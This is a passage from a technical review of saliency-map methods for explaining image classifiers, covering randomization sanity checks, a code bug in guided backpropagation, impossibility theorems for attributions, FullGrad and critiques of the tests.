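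To find out what score unrelated maps would get, Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps for 50 ImageNet images with maps of random noise, and random maps with each other. The averages were all within 0.005 of zero, except for one of 0.078 on the histogram measure. A score well above zero therefore means that two maps have something in common. But this calibration can't show whether that is the network or only the image, because the noise maps were unrelated to the images.

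### Results for each method

| Method | What happened as the weights became random | Verdict of Adebayo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changed | Passes |
| Grad-CAM | The map changed | Passes |
| Guided backpropagation | No change (later corrected) | Fails |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No change (later corrected) | Fails |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | The image stayed visible, but the signs changed | Depends on the measure |

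With the last two methods, the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, still showed its recognizable shape after Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of Inception v3. The unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and the histogram measure also indicated similarity to the original maps. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. An observer would probably say that the map had changed little, although the randomization had scrambled the network's evidence for and against the class.

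Randomizing single layers gave similar results. Integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of the input, whichever layer was randomized.

Some of the verdicts in the table are less clear than they appear. On Inception v3, the signed rank correlations are the same for the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The gradient gets a better verdict only because of the pictures and the other measures.

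Grad-CAM has among the highest SSIM scores, along with guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, so by this measure its maps barely changed. But SSIM may be a poor measure for Grad-CAM. The method stretches a small grid over the whole image, so a window of 5 by 5 pixels contains almost no variation, and large areas may be zero in both maps. That would be a reason to trust the other evidence for Grad-CAM, but anyone who used SSIM alone would have concluded that it failed.

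The gradient passes in the conference paper, but a workshop paper a few months earlier had judged it differently, which shows how much room there was for interpretation. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran the cascade on the same kinds of network, using 200 images per dataset and only the rank correlation. They concluded that random and trained networks produce similar explanations, including for the gradient. Its correlation with the original map fell at first but then stayed remarkably stable as they randomized the middle of the network.

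In the label test, the gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The guided backpropagation maps also changed, but for the network trained on shuffled labels they still gave positive relevance to most of the digit. In the integrated gradients and gradient times input maps, many signs changed but the digit remained easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

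### The error in the guided backpropagation maps

The most widely repeated result, that guided backpropagation doesn't respond at all to the weights, was partly a software error.

Before publication, a reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM pictures looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation pictures next to them, even in a corner where Grad-CAM was zero. This suggested an error, because Guided Grad-CAM is the product of the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps, so it must be zero wherever Grad-CAM is zero.

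Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, report that they could not confirm the earlier result that guided backpropagation is independent of the model's parameters. They trained the ResNet-50 architecture twice, once normally and once on images altered to fool it. The normal network's guided backpropagation maps included fine textures, such as a dog's hair, which the other network's maps mostly left out. The two networks had the same architecture but different weights, so the visible difference between their maps is evidence that guided backpropagation does depend on the parameters.

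Sixt and colleagues then confirmed a bug in the 2018 code that kept the maps of both guided methods identical when the early layers changed. Adebayo and colleagues published a correction. Guided backpropagation maps still don't depend on the weights of the higher layers, which Nie and colleagues had partly explained, but randomizing the lower layers does distort them. Adebayo and colleagues add that the map of a completely random network still looks a lot like the input, and that their overall findings stand.

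That is fair for the main conclusion. The higher layers combine features into classes, so a method that ignores them can't explain the choice of class. But the correction weakens the claim that such a method is independent of the model. It also casts doubt on a striking comparison in the paper, which uses an X-ray of a hand from a contest to estimate children's ages from their bones. The guided backpropagation maps of a trained network and a completely randomized one look almost identical for this image. Complete randomization includes the lower layers, so the bug may well have affected the comparison.

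The replication by Sixt and colleagues is better evidence that the problem is real. They repeated the cascade on 200 images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and measured SSIM. A group of methods, including guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and several versions of LRP, which the 2018 paper had not reported as failing, kept an SSIM close to 1 even after convolutional layers were randomized. DeepLIFT was again the exception. For the positive-only version of LRP, randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map. Because this reversal alone would lower the SSIM, they also compared the original with the inverted map and kept the higher score.

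### Edge detectors

Adebayo and colleagues first compared saliency maps with edge detection to find out why a map might survive randomization. An edge detector uses no network, so it would fail both tests completely. Guided backpropagation and its variants, whose maps most resemble an edge detector's output, were also the least sensitive to randomization.

They also blacked out everything except the edges in an image and computed the maps again. For guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the new maps looked similar to the old ones, so these methods seem to rely mainly on the edges.

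One reviewer objected that this resemblance is not surprising, since neural networks do process edges. If a network relies on outlines, a correct map would also look like the output of an edge detector. The comparison does show that a viewer can't tell by looking whether a map reflects what the network uses or only traces the edges in the image. If the edges fall on the bird's beak, the viewer is likely to conclude that the network recognized the beak. Showing that a map doesn't depend on the network requires the randomization test.

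### The input in the product

Integrated gradients and gradient times input both multiply a gradient term, which depends on the network, by a term that depends only on the image. Adebayo and colleagues tested which term dominates the product. They took an ImageNet image x, drew two random vectors u and v in place of gradients, and compared x ⊙ u with x ⊙ v, where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The products stayed similar even when u and v were very different.

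If a pixel is 0, both products are 0, and if one pixel has 20 times the value of another, it will usually have the larger product in both. The image therefore largely determines the sizes of the scores, but not their signs when u and v are equally likely to be positive or negative. Their signed correlation should then average zero, which matches the results for integrated gradients and gradient times input in the cascade.

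A reviewer thought the underlying problem was that these methods give the value zero a special role. In MNIST, zero at least means no ink, but in a photograph there is no obvious reason to treat black differently from gray or white. This objection is more basic than the one raised by the randomization tests, and the constant-shift test supports it.

A linear model w·x makes the two factors explicit. The gradient is w, and so is the SmoothGrad map, because the slope is the same at every noisy copy. With random weights, both would be pure noise. For integrated gradients with a baseline x̄, the paper gives (x − x̄) ⊙ w/2, which is half the correct value. The slope of a linear model is w all along the path from the baseline to the input, so its average is w and the map is

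(x − x̄) ⊙ w

The error comes from an extra factor α inside the integral. With it, the formula violates completeness, which Sundararajan and colleagues proved for integrated gradients and which requires the scores to add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input. For the model 2x1 − x2 at (3, 1) with a black baseline, the output rises from 0 to 5. The correct scores, 6 and −1, add up to 5, but the paper's formula gives 3 and −0.5, which add up to 2.5. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, since rescaling removes a factor of two. With random weights and a black baseline, integrated gradients still returns a noisy version of the input image.

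### A convolution with one layer

The gradient map doesn't contain the input as a factor, but it can still show the image's edges. Adebayo and colleagues explain this with a network that slides one 3 by 3 filter w over a grayscale image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Its gradient at pixel (i, j) is

∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ

where k and l run from −1 to 1 and a is 1 at positions where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. The pixel's relevance is a sum of filter weights, and the pattern of active ReLUs around the pixel determines which weights go into the sum. In a uniform area the pattern is the same everywhere, so every pixel gets the same relevance. At an edge the pattern changes, and so does the relevance.

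One dimension is enough to see this. Take a row of six pixels with the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and let the network add up ReLU(next pixel − this pixel) over the five neighboring pairs. The differences are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, so the output is 1. If the slope of a ReLU at zero counts as 0, only the third ReLU passes anything back. It gives −1 to the third pixel and 1 to the fourth:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
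|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The map marks only the edge. If we change the weights so that each unit computes ReLU(2 · next pixel − 3 · this pixel), the third unit is again the only active one, and the gradient is 0, 0, −3, 2, 0, 0. The values are different, but the edge is in the same place, and the two maps would look much alike after rescaling. A convolutional network's structure can therefore produce similar maps from different weights.

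The example depends on how the slope at zero is defined, though. Adebayo and colleagues define it as 1 rather than 0. All five of the original units are then active, their contributions cancel in the middle, and the gradient becomes −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, so the map marks the two ends of the row and misses the edge.

Slight unevenness in the image also spoils it. If the pixels are 0, 0.01, 0, 1, 1.01, 1, the gradient of the original network is −1, 1, −1, 0, 1, 0. The gradient depends on whether a ReLU is on, not on how strongly it responds, so a difference of 0.01 affects it as much as a difference of 1. Small differences in bright areas have less effect on filters whose weights don't sum to zero, because their response to a uniform bright patch is far from zero.

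One reviewer called the analysis of this network "rather hand wavy", and another doubted that edges in the map are a failure, since a network with one convolutional layer does detect edges. Both criticisms seem right. The formula shows how edges can appear in a gradient map, but a deep network has many layers of ReLUs, and Adebayo and colleagues say only that a similar principle may apply there.

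Adebayo and colleagues also point out that convolutional networks extract useful features even before training. In their workshop paper, they cite an experiment in which a simple classifier, using features from an untrained network, misclassified only 2% of MNIST test images. A map that changes little under randomization may therefore still contain information about the architecture. It is suitable only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough, which excludes most debugging.

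### The dispute over signs

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the developers of integrated gradients, quickly replied to the workshop paper's claim that random and trained networks get similar explanations. In *A Note about*, they argued that the analysis produced this result for their method because it took absolute values and included pixels whose score is zero by definition. They limited their case to integrated gradients on MNIST, and claimed only that the experiment had not shown the method to be untrustworthy, not that the method was trustworthy.

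The second choice matters because nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every one of them a score of zero, whatever the network computes. After taking absolute values, those zeros share the bottom of both rankings, and this alone produces a high correlation. If a share p of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other absolute scores are unrelated, the expected rank correlation for a large image is about

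3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

This gives 0.86 when half of the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. Sundararajan and Taly found the same effect in a simulation, where the correlation exceeded 0.8 with half of the values at zero. A correlation near 1 on MNIST is therefore what one would expect from two unrelated networks. (Yona and Greenfeld later raised a broader objection about the choice of task, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021).)

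They then repeated the cascade on 50 random MNIST images. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0.0. When they took absolute values but left out the black pixels, it dropped sharply as soon as they randomized the output layer and then leveled off at around 0.4.

The remaining 0.4 comes from the image, whose pixel values multiply the slopes in both maps. Sundararajan and Taly made pairs of maps by multiplying an image by random numbers, and the maps in each pair had an average correlation of 0.424. The trained and random networks' maps were about as similar, so nothing suggests that the random network's map had kept anything from the trained one.

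The most useful point in the reply is probably that the similarity scores need to be compared with the level that the image alone would produce. The noise maps in the conference paper's calibration don't provide that baseline. The paper's experiment with x ⊙ u and x ⊙ v comes close, but Adebayo and colleagues used it to explain the similarity after the fact rather than to set a threshold for passing the test.

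The two groups agree on the signed results. The conference paper added the signed rank correlation, which also falls to zero. Binder and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the original tests used unsigned maps, which is true of the workshop paper but only partly true of the conference paper. Integrated gradients depends on the weights by the signed measure, so the claim that it fails the test outright is wrong.

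But dropping the signs may not account for all of the similarity. Adebayo and colleagues computed SSIM and the histogram measure without taking absolute values, and the integrated gradients maps still scored as similar on both. Nearly flat patches may have raised the SSIM, or the measures may have picked up the bird's outline, which stays in the map whatever the signs are.

Sundararajan and Taly also pointed out that the pixel scores for the random networks add up to nearly zero. By completeness, their sum equals the difference between the logits for the image and the baseline, which shrinks toward zero as the weights become random. Rescaling the maps for display hides this change, which is a good argument for printing the sum next to the map. The shrinking sum is weaker evidence that the map is faithful, because a map that gave every pixel an equal share of the difference would have the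 same sum.

The remaining dispute is about how the maps look to a viewer. Sundararajan and Taly showed positive and negative scores separately and found that parts of an "8" switched from positive to negative as they randomized the network. The trained network's map seemed to highlight whole strokes, while the randomized networks' maps looked disjointed. Adebayo and colleagues also used different colors for the two signs, but worried that the digit was still so prominent that an analyst would accept the map. Neither group tested the maps on other people, and Sundararajan and Taly agreed that how viewers interpret the difference needs more work.

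## 2019 to 2024: proofs of what a saliency map cannot do

Kindermans and colleagues had criticized methods whose maps change when the computation doesn't, and Shrikumar and colleagues had criticized gradients for missing features whose effect has saturated. In 2019, Srinivas and Fleuret argued that such criticisms come from two requirements that, in general, no saliency map can satisfy together.

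### Weak dependence and completeness

Both requirements concern a piecewise-linear model f, which equals wᵢ·x + bᵢ in each region Uᵢ of input space. (The weights wᵢ and the constant bᵢ combine the effects of all the layers.)

- Weak dependence on inputs: within a region Uᵢ, the map S(x) is the same for every x and depends only on wᵢ and bᵢ.
- Completeness: there is a function φ such that φ(S(x), x) = f(x) for every model f and every input x.

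The gradient satisfies weak dependence because its map is wᵢ throughout the region. This definition of completeness is looser than the usual one because φ can combine the scores in any way, not just by adding them. A second version allows a baseline x₀ and requires φ to recover f(x) − f(x₀) from the maps of both images.

A reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper objected that φ could compute f(x) and ignore the map, which would make every map complete. The published definition prevents this by requiring the same φ to work for every model and to depend on the map.

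Srinivas and Fleuret list guided backpropagation and DeconvNet among the methods with weak dependence, but neither method meets their definition. Around (1, 1), the earlier hidden-layer network, 3ReLU(2x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2), and the network ReLU(5x1 − 4x2) both equal 5x1 − 4x2, so they have the same w and b. Both methods give (6, −3) for the first network and (5, −4) for the second, so their maps depend on more than w and b.

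### The proof

Suppose a rule for making maps satisfies both requirements, and let D be the number of pixels.

1. Take one region U and all the models that are linear there. Specifying w·x + b takes D + 1 numbers, D for the weights and one for the constant.
2. By weak dependence, w and b determine the map for the whole region. The map has only D numbers.
3. Some two different choices, (w, b) and (w′, b′), must therefore have the same map.
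4. At any x in U, φ receives the same map and the same x for both models, so it returns the same output. By completeness, w·x + b = w′·x + b′ everywhere in U.
5. Two linear functions that agree throughout an open region have the same weights and constant, which contradicts step 3.

With one pixel, for example, we might try to account for the constant by adding it to the slope. The models 2x + 1 and x + 2 would then both get a score of 3. At x = 2 they return 5 and 4, but φ receives only the score 3 and the input 2 in both cases, so it can't match both outputs.

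Srinivas and Fleuret infer step 3 from the number of dimensions alone, which leaves a gap, because a rule can pack two numbers into one by alternating their digits. A slope of 12 and a constant of 34 become 1324, and anyone who knows the rule can recover both numbers. This also works for infinite decimals, so some rules do satisfy both definitions. But their scores would be useless to a reader, because a tiny change in the slope can change the score a lot. With the same constant of 34, a slope just below 20 gets a score of about 1,395 and a slope of exactly 20 gets 2,304.

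The argument holds if the map is required to vary continuously with w and b. By a standard theorem of topology, a continuous function from D + 1 dimensions to D dimensions must give at least two different points the same value.

A baseline doesn't generally help. If the baseline lies in a different region that can vary independently, f(x) − f(x₀) depends on two sets of D weights and the difference between two constants, or 2D + 1 numbers in total. The two maps contain only 2D numbers.

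Srinivas and Fleuret list two exceptions. If the input and the baseline lie in the same region, as they always do in a linear model, the constants cancel. If a ReLU network has no biases, every constant is zero, so the output is the sum of each pixel value times its slope.

They call these corner cases, but Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, removed the biases from ordinary networks on purpose and found the loss of accuracy "surprisingly minor". Without biases, multiplying every pixel by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so the gradient stays the same all the way from a baseline of zeros to the image. Integrated gradients with that baseline therefore equals gradient times input and takes one backward pass instead of dozens or hundreds. The drawback is that the network has to treat zero as the absence of evidence.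 It gives every class a logit of 0 for an image of zeros, and it becomes more confident when all the pixel values are doubled.

The theorem is narrow because the gradient map lacks only one constant per region, and printing b next to the map would satisfy both requirements. In slides for a talk, Srinivas (2019) explained the impossibility by saying that maps can't express the nonlinear interactions in a network. Maps may have that limit, but without a baseline the proof already works for the linear model w·x + b, so it doesn't depend on nonlinearity.

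### Three inputs with the same slopes

The conflict matters more when it changes which pixel looks important. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with integrated gradients on a function of two pixels. A reviewer pointed out that their function isn't continuous, whereas a ReLU network is. This continuous function gives the same values at their three inputs:

c(x1, x2) = x1 + 3x2 + 2ReLU(x1 − 1) − 2ReLU(x2 − 1)

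Its slopes are (1, 3) when both pixels are below 1 and (3, 1) when both are above 1.

| Input | Output | Gradient | Integrated gradients from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | 8 | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | 16 | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

For (4, 4), a quarter of the path from the baseline lies in the region with slopes (1, 3) and the rest in the region with slopes (3, 1). The average slopes are 2.5 and 1.5, and multiplying them by 4 gives scores of 10 and 6. For (1.5, 1.5), two thirds of the path lies in the region with slopes (1, 3), so the second pixel gets the higher score.

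Srinivas and Fleuret find the scores at (1.5, 1.5) and (2, 2) counterintuitive because the output is more sensitive to the first pixel at all three inputs. Integrated gradients is misleading at (1.5, 1.5) if someone wants to know which pixel to brighten, because brightening the first pixel by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3, while brightening the second by the same amount raises it by only 0.1.

However, c is the sum of a function of x1 and a function of x2, so each pixel's contribution is clear. At (1.5, 1.5), setting the first pixel to 0 lowers the output by 2.5, and setting the second to 0 lowers it by 3.5. Integrated gradients gives exactly these scores, so they seem to be the right answer to a different question rather than a defect. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for completeness in cases where people use the output as a number, such as an insurance premium calculated from credit data.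 A customer needs the contributions to see what makes up the premium, and the slopes to see how a small change would affect it.

The reviewer who worried about how Srinivas and Fleuret process their maps also doubted that weak dependence is desirable, because it can make a map change abruptly between nearby inputs. Between (0.99, 0.99) and (1.01, 1.01), the gradient of c changes from (1, 3) to (3, 1), while the integrated gradients scores change only from (0.99, 2.97) to (1.03, 3.01). The abrupt change in the gradient correctly describes the slopes, but it will confuse a user who expects similar images to have similar explanations.

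### Full gradients

Srinivas and Fleuret's solution is to give scores to the network's biases as well as its pixels. For a ReLU network with biases bₖ,

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σₖ bₖ · ∂f/∂bₖ

The derivation treats each bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. The network then has no biases, so its output equals the sum of each input times its slope. A reviewer noted that earlier papers on LRP had already treated biases as inputs. Srinivas and Fleuret turned the idea into a method called full gradients, which returns the slopes ∂f/∂xᵢ and the bias terms bₖ · ∂f/∂bₖ.

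For the running example, f(x1, x2) = ReLU(2x1 − x2 + 0.5), the full gradient at (1, 1) consists of the slopes (2, −1) and a bias term of 0.5. The output is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the bias term accounts for the 0.5 that the pixel scores left out. At (3, 1), the slopes and the bias term are the same, and the output is 6 − 1 + 0.5 = 5.5. The full gradient is constant within the region and still accounts for the output. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the full gradient has three numbers for two pixels.

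In any region, the bias terms add up to the constant b. Completeness requires only this total, but the separate terms also show which neurons contributed to it.

Full gradients handle saturation without a baseline. The saturated model 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has two biases, both equal to 1. At x = 2, the ReLU is off, so the full gradient assigns the whole output of 1 to the bias outside the ReLU and nothing to x or the bias inside it. The arithmetic is correct, but it may not satisfy someone who wants to know how the input raised the output from 0 to 1.

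Other parts of a network can also act as biases. Batch normalization layers, for example, rescale signals using averages recorded during training. Srinivas and Fleuret found that the constants from these layers are often much larger than the ordinary biases. For activation functions other than ReLU, they treat the part of the output that the slope doesn't account for as a bias.

The reviewer doubted that people could use such a long list, since most uses require scores for pixels. A list of every neuron's activation would also account for the output, but it wouldn't be much of an explanation.

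### Combining everything into one picture

To get a picture, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the terms into a map called FullGrad. A convolutional layer applies each filter, with its bias, at every position, so the bias terms of one filter form a small image. FullGrad adds up these images and the gradient times input map:

FullGrad(x) = ψ(∇f(x) ⊙ x) + Σ ψ(bias terms of one filter)

The sum runs over all the filters in the convolutional layers. The function ψ takes absolute values, rescales them to between 0 and 1, and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

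This loses most of what made full gradients exact. Taking absolute values removes the signs, and rescaling each image separately removes the relative sizes, so the sum no longer determines the output. Biases in fully connected layers have no position in the image, so FullGrad omits them, and the 0.5 in the running example would be missing again. Enlarging a small grid also places a deep neuron's bias term at one spot, although the neuron responds to a much larger area. Because FullGrad gives one score per pixel, the impossibility theorem applies to it, as Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge.

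Keeping the signs wouldn't necessarily fix the saliency map. In the saturated model at x = 0.5, the output of 0.5 is the sum of 0.5 from the input, 1 from the bias outside the ReLU and −1 from the bias inside it. Adding the inner bias to the input's score would give −0.5, even though raising x raises the output. The reviewer used a similar example and thought it might explain why the method takes absolute values.

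Srinivas and Fleuret ran a perturbation test on ImageNet with VGG-16, replacing each method's lowest-ranked pixels with black and measuring how much the output changed. Blacking out the pixels FullGrad ranked lowest changed the output less than doing the same for the gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. They had first tried removing the highest-ranked pixels, but several methods then did about as well as a random ranking, probably because scattered black pixels disrupt the network. In remove-and-retrain on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, removing FullGrad's top pixels lowered accuracy more than removing those of any other method compared, including SmoothGrad-Squared, which had done well in the original benchmark.

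These are good results, but both tests have known biases. Tomsett and colleagues found that removing the lowest-ranked pixels can favor an edge detector, and Song and colleagues found that retraining favors blurry maps. FullGrad's enlarged layers probably benefit from the second bias.

On handwritten digits, the results depended on the test. One test removes pixels from an "8" to make the network see a "3", and measures how far the evidence shifts from one class to the other. Higher numbers are better here, whereas lower numbers are better in the perturbation test:

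| Method | Shift from "8" to "3" | Output change, lowest-ranked 50% removed | Output change, lowest-ranked 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 1.41 | 0.82 | 1.12 |
| Gradient | 11.92 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.81 | 0 | 0.44 |
| FullGrad | 8.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| FullGrad with signs | 12.93 | 0.19 | 0.63 |

FullGrad does worse than the plain gradient at turning an "8" into a "3" unless it keeps the signs, but keeping them worsens its score in the perturbation test. The differences in the first column are small compared with the standard deviations, which are about 18 to 21 for these methods.

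The perfect score for integrated gradients is probably an artifact. With a black baseline, the method gives black pixels a score of 0, so they rank lowest by absolute value, and "removing" a black pixel by painting it black changes nothing. Srinivas and Fleuret also suspect that the black-and-white images suit the method. They advise processing the maps to fit the evaluation that matters for the application. This is sensible, but it makes a good score on that evaluation less surprising.

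### Changes to an output bias

Srinivas and Fleuret also proposed a stricter version of the randomization tests, in which a map has to respond to any change of parameters that changes the function. Gradient maps fail it. In the network

f(x) = w₁ · ReLU(w₀x + b₀) + b₁

the slope doesn't depend on b₁ at all, and a small change to b₀ affects it only if the change switches the ReLU on or off. A test that randomizes weights and biases together wouldn't reveal this, because the new weights change the map anyway.

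An output bias can decide which class a network predicts. If a network has a large bias toward "husky", it may choose that label for an ambiguous photograph, and the gradient map for "husky" wouldn't show why. No pixel is responsible for the bias, but someone debugging the network would need to know about it.

Full gradients include the output bias, but the FullGrad saliency map generally omits it because it belongs to a fully connected layer. One reviewer asked for FullGrad's results on the actual randomization tests, since passing them in theory didn't guarantee that it would pass in practice.

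### Adding the same function to every logit

As Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out in 2020, adding the same function g(x) to the logit fᵢ(x) of every class changes the gradient maps but not the probabilities. Each exponential in the softmax gains the same factor, which cancels:

exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Adding g to every logit changes the gradient of each logit from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g. If g(x) = v·x, this adds v to the gradient map, and v can be any image. The integrated gradients map also changes, because the map for the new logit is the old map plus the map of g.

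*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated this with VGG-19, a deeper version of VGG-16. In the altered network, maps computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner whatever class the network assigned to the image. The alteration didn't change the maps computed from the probabilities.

One remedy is to explain the logarithm of the probability, whose gradient is

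∇ log pᵢ = ∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ

Adding the same function g to every logit adds ∇g to both terms of the log-probability's gradient, so ∇g cancels. In the earlier two-class example, where f is the logit of class A and the other logit is 0, the gradient of log p_A at (1, 1) is about (0.36, −0.18), and adding x2 to both logits doesn't change it.

When the network is nearly certain, the gradient of its output probability is close to zero, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise can easily dominate it. They also show that adding a tiny, rapidly oscillating wave to the training loss (−log pᵢ) can greatly change the loss's gradient while barely changing its value. A map computed from probabilities is therefore unaffected by shifts that leave the probabilities identical, but it can still change greatly when they change only slightly.

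Tests haven't produced a general rule for choosing whether to explain a model's probabilities or its logits. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), methods related to CAM did better with probabilities, methods that integrate gradients did better with logits, and the results for other gradient methods varied.

Ordinary training doesn't add an arbitrary picture to every logit, and gradient maps of ordinary networks tend to highlight objects. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that the logits also act as a rough model of what images in each class look like. The gradient of the "husky" logit would then show how to make the image more typical of huskies, which is different from showing what distinguishes huskies from other dogs.

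To test this, Srinivas and Fleuret trained versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 to make this implicit model more or less like the real data. The gradient maps did better in perturbation tests when the implicit model was more realistic and worse when it was less realistic. When used to rank pixels for the original network, maps from the network with the more realistic implicit model predicted the original network's behavior better than its own gradients did. This supports the hypothesis, but it also shows that a map can score well in a perturbation test without coming from the network under test. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend avoiding logit gradients for interpretation where possible.

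### What a complete map reveals about nearby images

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues studied what a user can infer about a model's behavior from a saliency map. Their theorem concerns methods that are linear and complete in the usual additive sense. When a model is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, these methods, which include integrated gradients and SHAP, give each pixel the change in its own function between the baseline and the input.

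The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any relevant behavior near the input with different behavior elsewhere, which neural networks easily satisfy. It further assumes that the question is about the model's behavior near the input, such as whether brightening a pixel a little would raise the output.

Three models with a single input show the problem. All of them return 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 2:

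| Model | Score at x = 2 | Output just above x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | Rises |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | Stays the same |
| 2x − 3ReLU(x − 1), for x ≥ 0 | 1 | Falls |

Completeness forces the score to be 1 in every row, so the score can't show whether the output is about to rise or fall.

Here, "no better than random guessing" refers to the sum of a test's sensitivity and specificity, which is 1 for someone who tosses a biased coin without looking at the map. Suppose a user looks at the score and answers "rises" with probability q. The rising and falling models have the same score, so q is the same for both. The user is right about the rising model with probability q (the sensitivity) and about the falling one with probability 1 − q (the specificity), which also add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of reading the map can guarantee a higher total across all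 the models in the class.

The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't imply that integrated gradients is right only half the time on real networks. Trained networks might behave regularly enough for large scores to be a useful hint, but this is an additional assumption about the network that can't be confirmed from the map.

The gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and it does distinguish the three models, with slopes of 1, 0 and −1. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question first and then answering it by running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs. For example, one can find out whether brightening a patch would raise the output by brightening it and running the model again. This takes more computation than one backward pass, but it measures the effect directly.

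*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) also proves a limit, treating an explanation as a simple model that approximates the network around an image. If the explanation fits one neighborhood well, it always fits some other neighborhood badly, unless a simple model can approximate the network everywhere. Choosing a method therefore includes choosing which changes to the image matter.

### When a map is informative

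The gradient's advantage disappears for questions about images at any fixed distance from the input. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider a user who knows only what kind of function the model is and its output for one input. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some combination of outputs the model could otherwise have produced on a random sample of other inputs.

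If the user knows that the model is linear, the gradient and the output determine the model. But if the model can also contain tiny wiggles, the gradient is uninformative. Altering the function only in a very small neighborhood of a point can change the gradient there while leaving the outputs on any finite sample of other inputs the same. Limiting the steepness of the function doesn't help, because the gradient can still change abruptly. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth for a similar reason. Any finite number of gradient or SHAP explanations is also uninformative in these cases.

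Günther and colleagues conclude that the problem is using local explanations for arbitrarily complex functions, not any particular method. They prove their results for tabular data and leave images for later work. They also deny that such explanations are useless. A hint that is sometimes wrong can still save time in debugging, but someone contesting a loan decision may need a correct conclusion.

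Explanations become informative when the user also knows that the model is simple enough. For SHAP, it is enough to know a limit on the depth of the trees. For gradients, it is enough to know how fast the slopes can change, or that they are stable around the input. At (1, 1), the running example's map stays (2, −1) for any change to the pixels shorter than 1.5/√5, or about 0.67, because the ReLU stays on within that distance. A user given this distance, the map and the output can predict the model's output exactly for every image within that distance.

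## 2021 to 2024: objections to the randomization tests and repaired versions

Adebayo and colleagues advised against methods whose maps stay similar when random weights replace the trained ones. But similar maps are a fault only if the trained and random networks respond to different parts of the image. In 2021, researchers began to argue that the usual test images make such a difference unlikely.

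### Images with one object

Yona and Greenfeld begin with MNIST, where each image contains only a digit. Even a random network may therefore respond mostly to the digit's strokes. A map that highlights the digit could then be correct for both the trained network and the random one, and the similarity of the two maps would be no evidence about the method. They suspect the same problem in ImageNet, where most photographs show a single centered object.

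A linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows how this can happen. For the image (1, 0), the output is w₁, and the first pixel contributes all of it. A correct map of contributions, rescaled and without signs, is therefore (1, 0) whenever w₁ is not zero. For the image (1, 1), the same method gives (1, 0) if the weights are (3, 0) and (0, 1) if they are (0, 3). So the method appears insensitive to the model on the first image and completely dependent on it on the second.

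*A Random CNN Sees Objects* (Cao and Wu, 2021) provides independent evidence that random networks respond to objects. Cao and Wu added up the last feature maps of ResNet-50 and used the cells with above-average values to locate the object. On ImageNet, the resulting box overlapped the true one by at least half for 51.9% of images with a trained network and 48.2% with a random one. A box around the whole photograph would also count as correct for some images, so the scores partly reflect how ImageNet photographers frame their subjects.

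Cao and Wu conjecture that ReLUs turn off more often in backgrounds than in objects because backgrounds have less texture. Replacing the ReLUs with an arctan function lowered the random network's accuracy to 36.6%, which is consistent with the conjecture. Replacing them with softplus, a smooth function that never quite reaches zero, gave 51.0%, so the effect doesn't require units to switch off completely.

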